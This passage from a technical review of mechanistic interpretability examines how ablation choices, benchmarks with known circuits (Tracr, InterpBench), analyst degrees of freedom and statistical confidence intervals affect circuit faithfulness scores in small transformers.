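The same circuit can score very differently under different ablations. Researchers don't know the true circuit in an ordinary model, so they can't say for certain which score is right. They can avoid this problem by building models whose mechanism they know and checking whether a measure scores the true account above false ones. Kumar and Ahuja's comparison of perfect and random explanations was a simple test of this kind.

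### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The programmer writes in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations that act on each position separately become MLPs, and those that move information between positions become attention heads.

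One program works out, at each position, what share of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the compiled network does this in two steps:

1. An MLP marks each "x", which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The network's residual stream has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the average, so a researcher knows exactly where each variable is.

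Compiled networks are unrealistically tidy. The compiler gives each variable its own directions and leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step that ordinary transformers use. Most of the weights and activations are zero. A measure could therefore work well on compiled networks but badly on ordinary ones.

### Training a network to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make known circuits more realistic in *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, they started from a compiled network, assigned each of its working parts to an attention head or MLP in a new network, and trained the new network with three goals:

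- It should give the right answer when nobody intervenes.
- Swapping the activation of an assigned component should change the output as it does in the compiled network.
- Swapping the activation of any other component should leave the output unchanged.

Earlier training methods lacked the third goal, and the resulting networks often did part of the computation outside the intended circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap succeeded every time on validation data. The last of the 86 models contains a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

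InterpBench models resemble ordinary models more than compiled networks do. On one task, the KL divergence between an ordinary model's weight distribution and a compiled network's was 6.87, compared with 0.16 for the InterpBench model's. But InterpBench models are still tiny, and each does only one task. The indirect object model has 6 layers with 4 heads each, while GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

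The known circuit may also be incomplete. Components outside it can still add a constant to the computation. Swapping activations doesn't detect this because it replaces the constant with the same value, but zero ablation removes the constant. In a model that compares the shares of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time, whereas mean ablation had no effect.

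Even mean ablation gave poor results on some tasks when Gupta and colleagues applied it to everything outside the circuit at once. Accuracy was between 63% and 100% on the 14 classification tasks, but 53% and 0% on the two tasks with numerical answers. The 0% is partly due to a strict standard that counted an answer as wrong if it changed by 0.05 or more. With a tolerance of 0.25, accuracy on that task was 84%.

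A circuit that researchers built into a model can therefore fail an ordinary sufficiency test. One possible reason is that they swapped only one component outside the circuit at a time during training, so other outside components could act as backups. For later models, they swapped random groups of outside components to discourage this.

### Finding the true connections and scoring well

If a circuit's score reflects the true mechanism, methods that find high-scoring circuits should also find the true connections. Mueller and colleagues tested this in MIB by training a model with a known indirect object circuit and measuring how well each method's importance scores picked out the circuit's connections. The table compares these results with the same methods' circuit-model distance (CMD) on GPT-2 small, where the true circuit is unknown. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

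| Method | AUROC for the known circuit (higher is better) | CMD on GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Ablating each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, resample ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Ablating each connection separately gave the best circuits on GPT-2 small but was worse than random at finding the known connections. Attribution patching with mean ablation did slightly better than the resampling version on the known circuit, but its distance on GPT-2 was about ten times larger. Mueller and colleagues point out that resampling has an advantage in the second column because they also used resampling to score the circuits.

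The columns come from different models, so they don't prove that CMD gives better scores to the wrong circuits. A stricter test would compare circuits within the same model.

### Ranking two circuits of the same size

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They took pairs of circuits of the same size and ranked each pair in two ways:

- The *validation score* is the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's on 100 prompts, with everything outside the circuit ablated. Lower is better.
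- *Held-out agreement* is the share of answers on 100 other prompts on which the circuit and the model agree, including the model's mistakes.

They calculated the validation score separately with resample, mean and zero ablation. For held-out agreement they always used resampling, taking the replacement activations from three other prompts. A pair of circuits counts as *misranked* if the circuit with the better validation score has the lower held-out agreement.

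The study covers ten InterpBench models and four tasks in ordinarily trained models. For each task, the researchers started from a reference circuit, either the one built into the model or one that earlier researchers had published. They replaced anything from a single connection to 75% of the circuit with parts from outside it, and then compared the altered circuits with one another:

| Task | Misranked, resample | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero |
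|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Choosing a later year (Greater-Than) | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Code documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Ten InterpBench tasks, range | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

Zero ablation did worse than chance on the later-year task, since random guessing would misrank at most half of the pairs on average. In the pairs it misranked on that task, the circuit it ranked higher had 25.5 points less held-out agreement than the other, on average.

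In an InterpBench model that swaps neighbouring items in a list, zero ablation misranked 72% of the pairs that compared the built-in circuit with an altered one, with an average loss of 61 points. The built-in circuit has 99.9% agreement, so the altered circuit must have scored better in nearly all of these misranked pairs. Mean ablation misranked none of the pairs.

### Circuits from discovery methods

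Altered circuits are artificial, so Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with circuits that four automated methods had found. Besides the two versions of attribution patching, they used ACDC, which tests connections one after another and removes those that matter little, and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep. These are the misranking rates for the four tasks in ordinarily trained models:

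| Discovery method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| With integrated gradients | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Resampling misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of discovered circuits, well above its rates for the altered circuits. This may be because the discovered circuits are often almost equally good, while many altered ones are obviously broken. On the indirect object task, altered circuits with a single replaced connection had 99% agreement on average, and those with 75% replaced had 48%. Resampling misranked 26% of pairs among the circuits with one replacement, compared with 6.1% across the whole set.

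Most mistakes under resampling were small. The median loss was 0.67 points, and the loss was 5 points or more for only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs. On a task with one answer per prompt, held-out agreement is calculated from 300 answers, so a loss of 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. The order of many of these pairs might reverse on a new set of prompts.

The zero-ablation results for the altered circuits are harder to dismiss. On the four tasks in ordinary models, the median loss was 14 points, and about two thirds of the misranked pairs lost at least 5 points.

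Switching to another score didn't solve the problem. For the discovered circuits under resampling, KL misranked 18.0% of pairs, the logit difference 16.4% and the difference in probability 17.6%. Sometimes all three scores ranked the worse circuit in a pair higher.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to *context distortion*. Components inside a circuit normally receive signals from components outside it, and ablation replaces those signals. A circuit may therefore score well because it performs well with the replacement signals rather than because it does what the model normally does.

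Suppose the main component for a task produces a logit difference of 3 × g, where g is a signal from outside the circuit that is always close to 1. A weaker component produces a logit difference of 1 without using g. Under resampling, g stays close to 1, so a circuit with the main component produces a logit difference of about 3, and one with the weaker component produces 1. Under zero ablation, g is 0, so the circuit with the main component produces a logit difference of 0.

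Resampling can cause the same problem if g varies between prompts, because a value from another prompt may not suit the current one. Li and Janson's spoofing is a similar idea, but they used it to explain why ablating a component does too much damage, whereas Geng and colleagues explain why the wrong circuit wins a comparison.

To test the explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits. In 53 pairs, a discovery method had found both circuits, and in the other 47, one was the reference circuit. They restored some of the signals that the intact model produces on the same prompt, leaving the two circuits and the other replacements unchanged. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random sets of signals, ranging in size from about 80% of the available groups down to 5%. A set counted as a success only if restoring it reversed the ranking on both the validation and held-out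 prompts.

They found a successful set for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, a set at the 5% level was enough, and it typically consisted of the signals to a single component. Resampling had caused 50 of the original misrankings, and restoring signals reversed 49 of those.

### Problems with the restoration test

The 96% success rate applies only to the pairs Geng and colleagues selected, which had a loss of at least 0.5 points and were misranked on both sets of prompts. This selection sensibly removes some of the noise, but it leaves out many of the near-ties that make up much of the total number of misrankings.

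A more serious problem is that the experiment has no control group. If the researchers restored every signal, both circuits would reproduce the model exactly and no longer differ. Restoring some of the signals might therefore reverse many close rankings, whether right or wrong. Applying the same search to correctly ranked pairs would show how often it reverses correct rankings. If it reversed most of those too, the result would show only that the rankings are fragile.

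The method may also favour the better circuit directly. Geng and colleagues allowed restoration at any connection missing from either circuit. If the worse circuit has a connection that the better one lacks, restoring that connection's signal adds information to the better circuit and leaves the worse one unchanged. They acknowledge that restored signals may contain information a circuit couldn't compute by itself.

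It is also debatable whether the example with g shows a distorted context or an incomplete circuit. If the main component works only when g is close to 1, a full account of the mechanism should arguably include the source of g. Geng and colleagues suggest that future methods should test whether such sources belong in the circuit.

### What held-out agreement measures

The word "misranked" implies that held-out agreement identifies the better circuit, but that measure also depends on an ablation. Running a circuit requires some replacement for the rest of the model, and Geng and colleagues chose resampling. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on the later-year task therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits differently, but not which ranking is right. Using resampling for both rankings also gives it an advantage over the other two ablations.

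The InterpBench results provide more independent evidence against zero ablation. The researchers built the circuits into the models, yet zero ablation often scored altered versions of those circuits above the originals. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that components outside the circuit can supply constants that zero ablation removes.

KL divergence and agreement can also differ without either being wrong. When the model is almost evenly split between two answers, a circuit can nearly match its probabilities and still give a different top answer. If KL divergence favoured that circuit over one that gave the model's top answers but had quite different probabilities, Geng and colleagues would count the pair as misranked. They recognize that the measures can differ but argue that the size of the losses is what matters. That argument is convincing for losses of 25 points but not for losses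 of less than one point.

Held-out agreement has problems on individual tasks as well. On the later-year task, it measures whether the circuit's answer is correct, not whether it matches the model's. On the code documentation task, even the published circuit agrees with the model only 34% of the time.

High agreement does not identify the true mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. In one InterpBench model, attribution patching with integrated gradients found 30 different circuits, all with 100% agreement and the same size as the built-in circuit, so at most one of them can be exactly the built-in circuit.

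However, some of their differences may be trivial. InterpBench specifies which components belong to a circuit, so Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of those components. This turned 20 listed connections into 127 in this model, and 30 into 587 in another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that keeping all outgoing connections makes a test easier, because components can use connections that the discovery method never identified. Keeping them all also means that two circuits can share the essential connections and differ only in ones that do very little.

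### From small models to large ones

A measure that ranks a false account above the true one in a small model cannot be reliable in general. The problem with zero ablation appears both in models with known circuits and in GPT-2 small.

The reverse inference is riskier. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a discovery method that fails on their InterpBench models won't work on large models either, but it may fail because of how they built theirs. Plain attribution patching did badly on InterpBench, while ACDC and attribution patching with integrated gradients did well. Attribution patching relies on gradients, which Gupta and colleagues found were very small in their models, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap succeeded.

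Error rates from small models don't carry over to ordinary models. For the discovered circuits, KL under resampling misranked 8.7% of pairs on InterpBench and 18.0% on the tasks in ordinary models. Ties may explain part of the gap, since they were common on InterpBench and never count as misranked. The best ablation can also vary by task. For altered circuits, mean ablation misranked more pairs than zero ablation on the indirect object task, but fewer on the other three tasks in ordinary models.

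The largest difference between test models and real ones may be how clearly a circuit stands out from the rest of the model. In InterpBench's indirect object model, swapping the activation of a typical component in the circuit changed the answer 99% of the time, and swapping one outside it almost never did. When Gupta and colleagues measured the same effect in GPT-2 small, excluding the first MLP, the typical effect was 1.4% for components in the published circuit and 0.8% for those outside it. Some components outside the circuit mattered more than some inside. A measure that can distinguish 99% from almost nothing may not distinguish 1.4% from 0.8%. To make the test models more realistic, Gupta and colleagues propose training each one to contain many circuits.

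## How much do the analyst's choices change the result?

Geng and colleagues found that zero ablation and resampling can rank the same two circuits in opposite orders. The replacement value is one of several choices an analyst makes before getting a score, and some of the others look too minor to mention in a paper.

### The choices behind a score

A circuit's score depends on at least ten choices:

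| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Task prompts | Which sentence templates, names and word orders |
| Counterfactual prompts | Unrelated names, swapped names, random noise added to the input |
| Component type | Layers, heads, neurons or features, or the connections between them |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, another input's activation, the least damaging constant |
| Token positions | Every position, or only those the account names |
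| Direction | Remove information from a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run |
| Set | Change the circuit, or everything outside it |
| Metric | Logit difference, probability, accuracy, KL divergence |
| Threshold | How large an effect earns a place in the circuit |
| Averaging | Average before or after dividing by the model's result |

Two options for each of ten choices would allow 1,024 specifications. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared how seven earlier studies ablated their models and found that no two used the same combination. One practical reason, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), is that each research group's code has its own ablation built in, so scores from different papers aren't comparable.

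The direction of a test can make it easier to pass. Suppose a researcher runs a corrupted prompt and restores the clean activations of the circuit's components. The clean signal can then leave those components along any connection, including ones that aren't in the circuit. If the researcher instead runs the clean prompt and ablates every connection outside the circuit, the signal can travel only through the circuit. Both tests check whether the circuit is sufficient, but the second is stricter.

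The component type matters for the same reason. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* took the connections that kept recurring in circuits from five Pythia language models and scored them in two ways. Keeping only those connections gave an accuracy between 0.12 and 0.62. Keeping every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection gave an accuracy between 0.51 and 0.99. The gap was largest, at 0.85, in the largest model.

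### Averaging before or after dividing

Suppose an analyst tests a circuit on two prompts:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Second prompt | 1 | 1.5 | 150% |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.75 | 100% |

The *ratio of means* divides one average by the other, which gives 1.75/2.5, or 70%. The *mean of ratios* averages the last column and gives 100%. Neither figure shows that the circuit is off by half the model's value on each prompt.

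The mean of ratios is also very sensitive to prompts on which the model barely prefers either answer. If the model's logit difference on the second prompt were 0.1, the circuit would recover 1,500% there, and the mean of ratios would be 775%, while the ratio of means would be 85%. On the indirect object task, Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and the mean of ratios was well above the ratio of means that Wang and colleagues had used.

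Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace such extreme scores to dividing by the full model's effect. On one sentence about subject-verb agreement, a circuit with 31 connections in GPT-2 small missed the model's effect by 27%, while a larger circuit missed it by about 8,000%. The worst scores tended to come from sentences where the full model's effect was close to zero. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be larger where the model's effect was larger. They conclude that the spread across prompts is "largely benign", and that an overall score should penalize misses less on prompts with small effects, as the ratio of means does.

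This explains the outliers well, but it is less reassuring about ordinary prompts, because Miller and colleagues also found a spread of up to 50 percentage points within the middle half.

### The indirect object circuit under other methods

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They had mean-ablated whole heads outside the circuit, and had also ablated the circuit's own heads at positions where the account gave them no role. Miller and colleagues varied this procedure:

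- Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although for connections the difference could have been due to chance.
- Ignoring token positions, so that a head in the circuit was left intact either everywhere or nowhere, lowered the score.
- Averaging over a larger set of reference prompts raised it.
- The score was higher when the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary ... John", than when it came second.

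Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as connections at particular positions, so the most direct test of their account is to ablate connections at those positions. Under mean ablation, that test gave a median score well over 100%.

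Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other published circuits. One was for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they resampled instead, it was never right, because the replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, because it had to overcome a signal for the wrong sport, whereas under mean ablation it only had to add a signal for the right one. The 0% doesn't refute the original researchers, who wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, not to find a complete circuit.

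### When the true circuit depends on the ablation

There is not always a single correct circuit that some ablations reveal better than others. We can see why in a compiled model that Miller and colleagues used, the Tracr network that computes what share of the letters so far are "x". Its attention head needs both the marks that show where each "x" is and the position of each letter. The position reaches the head through a direct connection from the input.

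That connection carries the same information for every input, since the third letter is always in third place. Resampling preserves this information and zero ablation destroys it, as with the constants in the InterpBench models, so the circuit needs the connection only under zero ablation. Even though the researchers know the value and purpose of every weight in this network, two different sets of connections can correctly be called the circuit.

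Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one, and three discovery methods based on resampling seemed to miss part of it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and compared all three with the resampling circuit instead. All three methods recovered that circuit perfectly.

The same ambiguity exists in GPT-2 small. Some mechanism in the model has to determine that the next word is a name before the model can choose between "John" and "Mary". Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include that mechanism, and mean ablation for those who want to take it for granted. This is sound advice for deciding what to include, but a low score under zero ablation may still come from a missing constant or an off-distribution state.

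Researchers sometimes choose an ablation partly based on its results. In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team got good scores more easily by patching in activations from other inputs, but found the resulting circuits unsatisfying. They used mean ablation instead, which gives more complete circuits. Preferring the harder test is reasonable, but another team might have found different circuits satisfying.

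### Raising a score without changing the explanation

A score can also change while the explanation and the model's ordinary predictions stay the same. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues showed this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) for explanations that highlight the important words in a text. One of the scores they raised was comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's confidence drops when those words are removed.

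They trained a detector to recognize whether a text was complete, consisted only of highlighted words, or had lost its highlighted words. Then they wrapped the original model in a simple rule:

1. If the text is complete, return the original model's output.
2. If only the highlighted words remain, report 100% confidence in the label they supported.
3. If the highlighted words are missing, report 0% confidence in that label.

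Suppose the model is 70% confident that a review is positive, and 40% confident after the highlighted words are removed. Comprehensiveness is then 0.3. With the wrapper, the model's confidence after removal falls to zero, so comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, the highest value possible for that review.

| Explanation method and data | Comprehensiveness before | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, film reviews | 0.18 | 0.89 |
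| LIME, film reviews | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words, film reviews | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients, yes/no questions | 0.03 | 0.73 |

With the wrapper, highlighting words at random scored higher than any real method did without it. The trick works because nobody writes reviews with the important words missing, so the model's developer can choose the model's output on such texts without affecting ordinary use.

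The wrapped model is technically a different model, and on fragments of text it does depend on whether the highlighted words are there. A company that reports scores for its own model could raise them this way, but an analyst studying someone else's model couldn't. The experiment also shows how much of the score comes from behaviour on texts the model will never see in practice.

Hsia and colleagues also beat EVAL-X, a measure designed to catch a different trick, in which an explanation only encodes the predicted label. EVAL-X trains a separate model to predict the true label from randomly masked texts, then checks how well that model does with only the highlighted words. They highlighted the ten words in each review most typical of the original model's predicted label, using no other information from that model. The separate model was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the original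 model's 92.5% to pass.

### Thousands of specifications at once

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied many choices together to see whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion. The motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit is poor documentation if a second analyst using the same software would report an incompatible one.

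The study used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. It varied seven things: the discovery method's objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time, leaving 15,840 of the 18,480 specifications Mahale had preregistered.

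A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim. The claim stated whether early, middle or late layers dominate the circuit, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed, so there were nine possible claims. The *flip rate* is the chance that two specifications drawn at random give different claims:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that gave claim c. If five of ten specifications gave one claim, three gave a second and two gave a third, the flip rate would be 1 − (20 + 6 + 2)/90, or 69%.

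Only 7,561 specifications gave a claim. For the other 52.3%, no circuit met the threshold. The share with no qualifying circuit was 0.3% for comprehensiveness, 63% for KL divergence, 68% for logit difference and 78% for sufficiency. As a result, just over half of the claims came from comprehensiveness, although it was used in only a quarter of the specifications.

Among the specifications that did give a claim, the flip rate was 73.2%. Mahale then held some things fixed:

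| Held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also removed from the claim | 27.1% |

Agreeing on a metric helped more than agreeing on any other single choice, but analysts who did so would still have made different claims more than half the time. Circuit size, which in this study followed from the analysts' other choices, made a much bigger difference. A third of the circuits had 10 connections and 27% had 10,000.

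The most common claim, from 41% of the specifications, was that the circuit is distributed and dominated by early layers. The next, from 28%, was that it is sparse and dominated by late layers. These claims could both be true, although Mahale regards them as contradictory. A circuit of 10 connections might contain only the final steps that copy the name, while one of 10,000 might contain nearly everything that feeds into them. The 27.1% is a better estimate of real disagreement because it comes from comparing only circuits of the same size, and only by where they are in the model.

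The flip rates behind this average varied with circuit size. When Mahale fixed the circuit size but still included it in the claim, the flip rate was between 34% and 58% for each size up to 2,000 connections. At 5,000 and 10,000 connections it was zero, because every circuit led to the same claim.

When size was held fixed, discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones, with flip rates of 27.5% and 42.3% respectively. Pooling all sizes gave random circuits a flip rate of 67.7% and made the discovered circuits seem less consistent than chance. The pooled comparison is misleading because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 heads and MLPs, so it always produces the same claim. Consistency therefore doesn't prove accuracy, since these large random circuits are perfectly consistent even though they explain nothing.

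The flip rate treats all surviving specifications as equally likely. Analysts tend to follow a few conventions, so two of them might agree more often than the study suggests. They might also agree less often, because the software left out some defensible options, such as optimal ablation. The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160m but has not yet run it.

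### Do different circuits carry out the same computation?

The strongest objection to this kind of study is that two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. They built prompts from words in four frequency ranges, from rare to very common, plus a mixed set, and extracted three circuits for each set in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75 circuits.

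The circuits differed a great deal. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same frequency range. But a circuit extracted from one sample of prompts was about as accurate on the other samples, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

Some connections appeared only in circuits from one frequency range, but two results suggest that the model has no special mechanism for rare words. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added these connections to the shared core, accuracy on the other ranges rose by 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on the range they came from. In the four larger models, at least 94% of internal swaps between frequency ranges made the model output the source's answer.

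To check that their method could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

If Mahale's circuits were interchangeable in this way, the flip rate would show only which of many equivalent circuits the software happened to find. Mahale replies that they are not interchangeable. Pairs of circuits agreed on whether an example was right or wrong 60.3% of the time, but circuits with similar accuracy will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

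kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For Mahale's circuits it was 0.015, so knowing which examples one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another got right.

This shows that the circuits don't behave identically, but it is weaker evidence that they represent different mechanisms. Accuracy ranged from about 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. Circuits that are wrong half the time are barely doing the task, so their disagreements don't reveal two ways of doing it. The most accurate circuits make few mistakes, and the replacement activations may determine which examples they get wrong, so the same circuit could fail on different examples under different ablations.

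Correcting for chance also weakens some evidence on the other side. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. Those circuits were correct on about 88% to 96% of examples, so chance alone would make pairs agree on roughly 79% to 92%. Their case therefore depends on the transfer results and the swaps, which are much stronger evidence.

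The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept the method fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale mostly changed the method. One method may well find interchangeable circuits on different inputs even if different methods find circuits that aren't interchangeable. Either way, a single circuit doesn't uniquely identify the mechanism, which is the non-identifiability problem that swap tests also face. Running Mahale's circuits under one common ablation, and testing whether the parts specific to each circuit are useful to the others, would help settle what their differences mean.

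### Different questions and random noise

Some of an analyst's choices change the question being asked, while others only add noise to the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) similarly distinguishes variation due to a limited data sample from variation due to the method.

Even when the prompt distribution is fixed, the choice of sampled prompts adds noise to the result. Méloux and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data and extracted a new circuit each time. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in at least one of them. Estimating each connection's effect from gradients, instead of measuring it exactly, added more noise. In GPT-2 small, a connection's exact effect varied across prompts by about half its average, while the estimated effect often varied by more than its average.

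Better methods can reduce this kind of noise. Integrated gradients weights the slope at every step equally. Wu and colleagues instead weight each slope by how far the activation moves during that step. Suppose an activation moves by 0.9 while the slope is 2, then by 0.1 while the slope is 0. The output changes by 1.8, which is what the weighted version gives, whereas equal weights give 1. When Wu and colleagues used the weighted version, circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts often overlapped more than with equal weights, and otherwise about as much.

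Changing the strength of an intervention, by contrast, changes what is being tested. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding varying amounts of random noise to the input. A small amount tests which components respond to slight deviations, and a large amount tests which respond to drastic ones, so there is no reason to expect the same circuit in both cases. What is being tested also depends on the replacement value (as the compiled network shows), the direction of the test, and the choice between components and connections.

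Analysts can change the question they are answering without noticing, because the score may stay almost the same. On the later-year task in a small Llama model, Méloux and colleagues changed both the replacement value and the way they combined effects across prompts. The two resulting circuits disagreed with the model on 19% and 20% of prompts. But the first had 28 connections, the second had 10, and they shared only three.

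The wording of prompts is harder to classify. Most analysts mix several templates and treat the differences between them as noise. Wu and colleagues found circuits for individual sentences, and these circuits grouped by template. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups whose circuits had almost no overlap. If that is typical, a circuit averaged over templates may describe a mixture that the model never uses on any one sentence. This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found when they paraphrased prompts. But they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and averaging may have hidden the differences that Wu and colleagues saw.

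The threshold is another borderline case. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, pruned the same network of effects with nine different settings, and the results had an average overlap of 0.33 in one model and 0.35 in another. The low overlap is partly by design, since some settings kept few components and many connections while others did the reverse. Parekh therefore keeps only the connections that survive every setting. Copying the activations of the surviving components between prompts moved the output towards the other prompt's answer nearly three times as much as copying the same number of random components. Keeping only the shared connections is a good way to find the parts that matter most, but it can't recover a part that a strict threshold wrongly removed.

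Averaging reduces noise, but it makes no sense to average a zero-ablation score with a resampling score if the two measure different things. It is better to report them separately or show that the conclusion holds under both. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that its method of finding backup heads in GPT-2 small beats ranking heads by ablating them one at a time, whether the replacement is zero, mean, resampled or random. The method's AUC stayed between 0.94 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect, while the one-at-a-time ranking scored between 0.60 and 0.75.

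## How certain is a reported score, and what keeps an analyst from choosing it?

Suppose 90 of 100 interchange interventions have the result an account predicts. The analyst reports an interchange intervention accuracy of 90%, but another 100 interventions from the same distribution might easily give 85% or 94%. Reporting only the 90% leaves out this uncertainty, and it is even more misleading if the analyst watched the results come in and chose when to stop.

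Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured the harm such watching does by simulating experiments on two groups with no real difference. A researcher who runs a standard test once will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The rate rises to 22% if the researcher starts with 10 people per group, tests again after adding one person to each group, and repeats this until the test finds a difference or each group reaches 50.

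Searching for particular results can also distort a score. If an analyst checks 20 components that do nothing, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. An analyst who runs more tests wherever an account fails will make it look less faithful than it is on average.

### Intervals for a fixed number of tests

Asiaee addresses these problems with Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), a method that puts intervals around existing scores. The analyst first declares the input distribution D and the intervention distribution Π over which the score is averaged.

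If the analyst fixes the number of tests, n, in advance, the Hoeffding bound gives an interval around the observed average:

half-width = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

Here δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true average, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With 100 swaps the half-width is 0.136, so an observed 90% could mean anything from 76% to 100%. To find how many tests a half-width of 0.02 requires, the analyst solves for n:

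n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.02²) = 3.689 / 0.0008 ≈ 4,612

Halving the interval's width again would take four times as many samples. The bound is conservative because it holds for any scores between 0 and 1. When each score is either a success or a failure, an exact calculation narrows the interval for 90 successes out of 100 to about 82–95%.

An analyst who scans many components can divide δ among them. For the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, this raises the number of tests required per head from 4,612 to 10,824.

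### Intervals that allow repeated checking

The fixed-sample interval is valid only if the analyst doesn't stop early because the result looks good. CIF can also produce a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with probability 1 − δ, all contain the true average. The simplest version spreads δ over every possible stopping point, allowing an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) at test n. The analyst can then check the result after every test and stop at any time, but now needs about 31,100 tests to reach a half-width of 0.02.

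A version based on betting is much cheaper when the scores vary little. For each possible value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against m. Each test multiplies the money by

1 + λ × (score − m)

where λ is the size of the bet. Suppose m is 0.8 and λ is 0.5. A success multiplies the money by 1.1 and a failure multiplies it by 0.6. If the true average really is 0.8, the gambler breaks even on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. After 32 successes in a row the gambler has more than 20 units, so the analyst can rule out 0.8. CIF adjusts the bets as results arrive and keeps every value of m that it has not ruled out.

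Asiaee checked the simple and betting intervals in 500 simulated runs per setting, including runs in which the analyst looked at the interval after every 10 tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The simple intervals always contained the true average. The betting intervals contained it in at least 93% of runs and met the stated confidence level in every setting.

### Searching for failures without changing the question

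CIF also lets an analyst concentrate on suspected failures. Suppose a tenth of the swaps in Π involve rare names, half of those fail, and all other swaps succeed. The true failure rate is 5%. After noticing the pattern, the analyst draws half of the new swaps from Π and chooses only swaps with rare names for the other half. Now 55% of the new swaps involve rare names, and 27.5% of all the new swaps fail.

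To correct for this, the analyst multiplies each score by a weight:

weight = probability of the intervention under Π / probability of drawing it now

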